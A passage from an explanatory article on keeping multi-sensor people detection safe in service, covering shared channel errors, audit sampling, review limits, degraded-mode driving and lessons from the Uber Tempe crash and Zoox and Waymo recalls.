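- What do the channels share, including clocks, mountings, code libraries, training data, labels and test software?
- Where can one channel detect people and another cannot, and what does the alarm rule do there?
- What happens in the first minute after a channel freezes?
- Does each redundancy claim concern random hardware failures, software faults or the errors of a trained model?
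- If the argument cites an integrity level, where is the separate evidence on missed people?
- Who can change a threshold or the alarm rule, and what would make them want to?
- Which single finding would make the makers withdraw the top claim, and who is looking for it?

The question about people whom every channel missed is a good place to start, because testing for longer against the same reference will not reveal those people.

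## Keeping the assumptions true in service

The evidence for the yard vehicle comes from clean, aligned sensors, one version of the software and weather from a limited period. All of these change after approval, and a vehicle with several channels can lose its safety margin before anyone notices.

Suppose dirt builds up on the camera lens until the camera channel misses 5% of people instead of 1%. If errors are independent, the two-of-three rule then misses people in 0.24% of encounters instead of 0.08%, which is more than twice the target. But at one encounter an hour, the vehicle would miss one person about every 420 hours instead of every 1,250, a difference nobody would notice by watching it drive. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

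### How the combination gets worse

Vibration and heat can gradually turn a sensor on its mount until its reports no longer match the other channels' reports of the same person. The vehicle may then not stop, even though each channel still detects everyone it detected before.

A channel can also fail without an error message. If the thermal image freezes, for example, the system's miss rate rises to 3%, because the camera and radar must then both report a detection.

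Conditions in the yard also change. The vehicle passed its test on the assumption that 5% of encounters are hard. If fog and dark mornings raise that share to 9% in winter, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.00088 to 0.0012, even with the same sensors and software. Moving the vehicle to a foggier yard would also raise the bound.

People also change the system, usually because of false alarms. Suppose the vehicle keeps stopping at one signpost because the camera mistakes the post for a person and the thermal camera mistakes the exhaust of a lorry idling beside it for a person too. A technician raises the thermal channel's threshold until the stops end, and the channel now misses 10% of people instead of 2%. If the channels' errors are independent, the system's miss rate rises to 0.0032.

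The technician's problem is real, because unnecessary braking can cause accidents. Zoox, a driverless taxi company, told NHTSA that in April 2024 one of its test vehicles wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. NHTSA analysed hard braking by Zoox vehicles and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. In the yard, moving the signpost would be safer than changing the threshold. Anyone who does need to change a threshold should first replay recorded encounters with the new setting and count the misses.

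### Why falling disagreement can mislead

Retraining can do more damage than dirt on a sensor, and the usual measurements may still show an improvement. If a team saves money by using the radar's reports to label new camera images, the camera network may learn to ignore the kinds of people the radar misses.

The table shows two possible results of a year's work on the foggy yard's camera and radar channels. All figures are counts per 10,000 encounters, and the figures for the two results are invented.

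| | Before | Better channels | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radar reports | 81 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the camera reports | 181 | 90 | 90 |
| Total disagreements | 262 | 130 | 130 |
| Neither reports | 19 | 10 | 110 |
| All camera misses | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| All radar misses | 200 | 100 | 200 |

Disagreement halves in both cases, and the log contains only the first three rows. In the last column, the camera learned from the radar's labels. It now finds more of the people the radar finds, but misses more than half of those the radar misses. If the team scores the camera against the radar's reports, its miss rate seems to fall from 0.83% to 0.41%. But its true miss rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and the two channels miss the same person in 1.1% of encounters, 11 times the system's target. The thermal camera can't make up for this, because the two-of-three rule requires two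 reports to stop the vehicle.

In real data, the same level of disagreement can occur with very different numbers of joint misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each found.

| Distance | Only one detector finds the object | Neither finds it |
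|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% |

The detectors disagree about equally often at the shortest and longest distances, but they both miss 11 times as many objects at the longest. Beyond 50 metres they agree more than at 30–50 metres mainly because both fail. (The miss rates are high partly because the count includes barely visible objects and treats a badly placed detection as a miss. They don't indicate how often a vehicle would miss someone over a whole encounter.)

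Disagreement can also rise because a channel has improved. When Cao and colleagues replaced the camera detector with better ones and left the lidar detector unchanged, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found rose from 6.4% to 9.5% and then to 13.7%. The additional pedestrians were ones the lidar had already been missing. The makers should therefore count "only the camera" and "only the radar" separately, since a single disagreement rate doesn't show which channel changed.

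To retrain safely, the team needs labels from a source outside the vehicle, such as the tags and lamp-post cameras from the original test. It should also keep some of the labelled encounters out of training and replay them through the old and new versions. The comparison should cover the misses that the channels share as well as each channel's own, because a retrained camera network that is slightly better on its own can still make the combination worse.

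### Recording and checking each channel

The makers should log each channel's reports before the alarm rule combines them. For each report, they need the score, position and time, along with the software version, the settings and the weather. They also need the distance and direction. On nuScenes, for example, Cao and colleagues found that the camera lagged further behind the lidar towards the rear of the car than towards the front, probably because the rear camera has a wider-angle lens.

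Storing all the raw data as well may cost too much. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre for one vehicle's sensors. The paper's monitoring system saves data only when it raises an alarm. One part of the system compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network find in a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. In a car park test, the camera network classified a poster of a car as a truck, the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle, and the test car made an emergency stop.

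Limiting the comparison to this zone avoids many harmless disagreements. But a recorder that starts only when the channels disagree will never save an encounter with someone both channels missed, so the makers should save some randomly chosen periods too.

A second part of the system looks for scenes unlike the training data. It raised an alarm for a person lying in the road. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the network on that recording, the alarm no longer appeared when they repeated the scene. They describe the test as qualitative, and it gives no miss rate for people lying down in other places or positions, so the missing alarm does not prove that the problem is fixed.

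To find joint misses, the makers have to audit the times when the vehicle detected nobody. A detector's scores are not enough for this. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection to score.

The auditors use the outside reference (the tags or lamp-post cameras) to list the times when someone was in the vehicle's path, then choose a random sample of those times and check whether the vehicle reacted. Checking a random sample of "nothing there" decisions instead would be far too slow, because at the target rate the vehicle misses one person in 1,000 hours, during which it makes about a million such decisions.

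Suppose auditors check 300 encounters a month, which a vehicle working 5,000 hours a year provides in about three weeks. If the system misses 0.0008 of encounters, they have a 21% chance of finding at least one miss and a 2% chance of finding at least two. If retraining has raised the rate to 0.011, those chances are 96% and 84%. One miss is therefore a reason to investigate, and two are a reason to stop relying on the safety argument until someone has explained them. The audit is too small to show that the system still meets its target, because that takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. A fleet of ten vehicles would provide that many in about three weeks, if the auditors checked every encounter.

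### Limits that trigger a review

The makers should set limits before the vehicle enters service, so that nobody chooses limits that explain away a bad result. The limits below cover the main assumptions from the safety argument.

| What the makers track | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People whom only the camera missed | 5 in a week | Clean and inspect the camera |
| People in a row whom one channel missed and the other two reported | 2 | Treat the channel as lost |
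| Average sideways gap between one channel's positions and the others' | 20 cm at 10 m | Realign the sensor |
| Disagreement in any one condition | Doubles or halves without a known cause | Audit more encounters in that condition |
| Share of hard encounters | 6.5% in a month | Recalculate the miss rate |
| Misses found in 300 audited encounters | 1, or 2 | Investigate, or stop the vehicle |
| Changes to thresholds, labels, software or the site | Any | Replay the reserved encounters before use |

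Each limit is a compromise between late warnings and false ones. The vehicle meets about 100 people a week, so a clean camera misses about one and a dirty camera that misses 5% misses about five. A limit of five misses a week would trigger a needless inspection about once every five years, but it would detect the dirty camera in only 56% of weeks. The makers could shorten the delay by putting a heated dummy beside the gate and checking that every channel reports it in the right place whenever the vehicle passes. An easy target like this reveals frozen images and misalignment, but not a small loss of performance in fog.

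The limit of two missed people in a row would reveal a frozen thermal image after about two hours. If its misses were independent, a working thermal channel would miss two people in a row by chance about once in 2,500 pairs of encounters. This would happen more often in fog, when treating the channel as lost would be sensible anyway.

### Driving with a lost channel

Once the software knows that a channel has failed, the vehicle can stop, slow down or keep to conditions that the remaining channels handle well. If it carries on as before, the average miss rate depends on *t*, the share of encounters that take place in the degraded state, and *m*, the miss rate in that state:

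average = (1 − *t*) × 0.00088 + *t* × *m*

Here 0.00088 is the upper bound from the test with all three channels. The table shows how large *t* can get before the average reaches 0.001. It uses the channels' original error rates and, in the last row, the foggy yard's joint misses.

| What still works | Miss rate meanwhile | Largest share of encounters | Hours in a 5,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
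| Camera and radar, both must report | 0.03 | 0.4% | 20 |
| Radar alone | 0.02 | 0.6% | 31 |
| Camera alone | 0.01 | 1.3% | 66 |
| Camera or radar, either is enough | 0.0019 | 12% | 590 |

Under the rule in the last row, the vehicle makes three false stops an hour. These stops alone would take up 12% of the time, which exceeds the operator's limit of about 3%, or 150 hours.

These allowances depend on failures happening at random times. If wet snow blinds the radar and the thermal camera, the vehicle has only its ordinary camera just when that camera performs worst. If the camera's miss rate is 10% in such conditions, the 66-hour allowance falls to about six hours. A yearly average can also hide a high risk to a few people, because anyone in the vehicle's path while it runs on its camera alone is ten times as likely to go undetected as the target allows.

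The makers could instead narrow the operating domain, so that a vehicle with only its camera working drives in daylight and clear air, avoids low sun and slows down near trailer ends. Of the camera's 100 misses in the foggy yard, this would leave only the 15 in which a person crouched without moving. If the permitted conditions cover 6,000 of the 10,000 encounters, the miss rate is 0.0025, still two and a half times the target. To make up for this, the vehicle would have to slow down enough that only one miss in 25 ended in a collision, instead of one in ten. Since a yard vehicle can usually stop safely where it is, the simplest choice is to stop it until someone repairs the second and third channels.

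A vehicle on a public road may have to keep moving until it finds a safe place to stop, but its operator can restrict where the fleet drives. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire, then braked hard and swerved before it stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that, until new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires.

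### What failed in accidents and recalls

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The system reported no sensor failures.

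The software treated the lidar's detection as a new object, although the radar had already estimated her speed. It then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, the system planned only to slow down gradually, because it was designed not to brake hard when doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

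From 44 miles per hour, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits. At that speed, it covered this distance in 2.1 seconds, and the radar had detected her early enough to leave more than twice that time. The sensors therefore worked, but the software that linked their detections over time failed, as did the later stages that predicted her path and controlled the brakes.

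The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, which removed a layer of redundancy. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and made the Volvo system available during tests.

In May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi lost track of someone in a different way. An electric scooter hit the stationary robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could fail to keep detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle when it was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 metres per second. Zoox halted all its driverless vehicles and updated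 the software in 270 vehicles before resuming service. This was a failure of detection and tracking software. The report does not attribute it to any sensor, but it also does not specify which sensors had the rider in view or how the software combined their data.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern later stages. In April, six of its robotaxis drove past signs for closed ramps into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven more entered lanes under construction near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception failure, but the second is a planning failure, which another sensor would not correct. In a separate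 recall, according to NHTSA (2026), the software could slow the vehicle for standing water and then drive into it.

Waymo updated its software and began to return to motorways on 25 June. In November, after further incidents in construction zones, California barred its vehicles from motorways, and the company stopped motorway driving nationwide and filed another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

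A software fix therefore needs the same checks in service as the original system. NHTSA is now examining whether an earlier update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.
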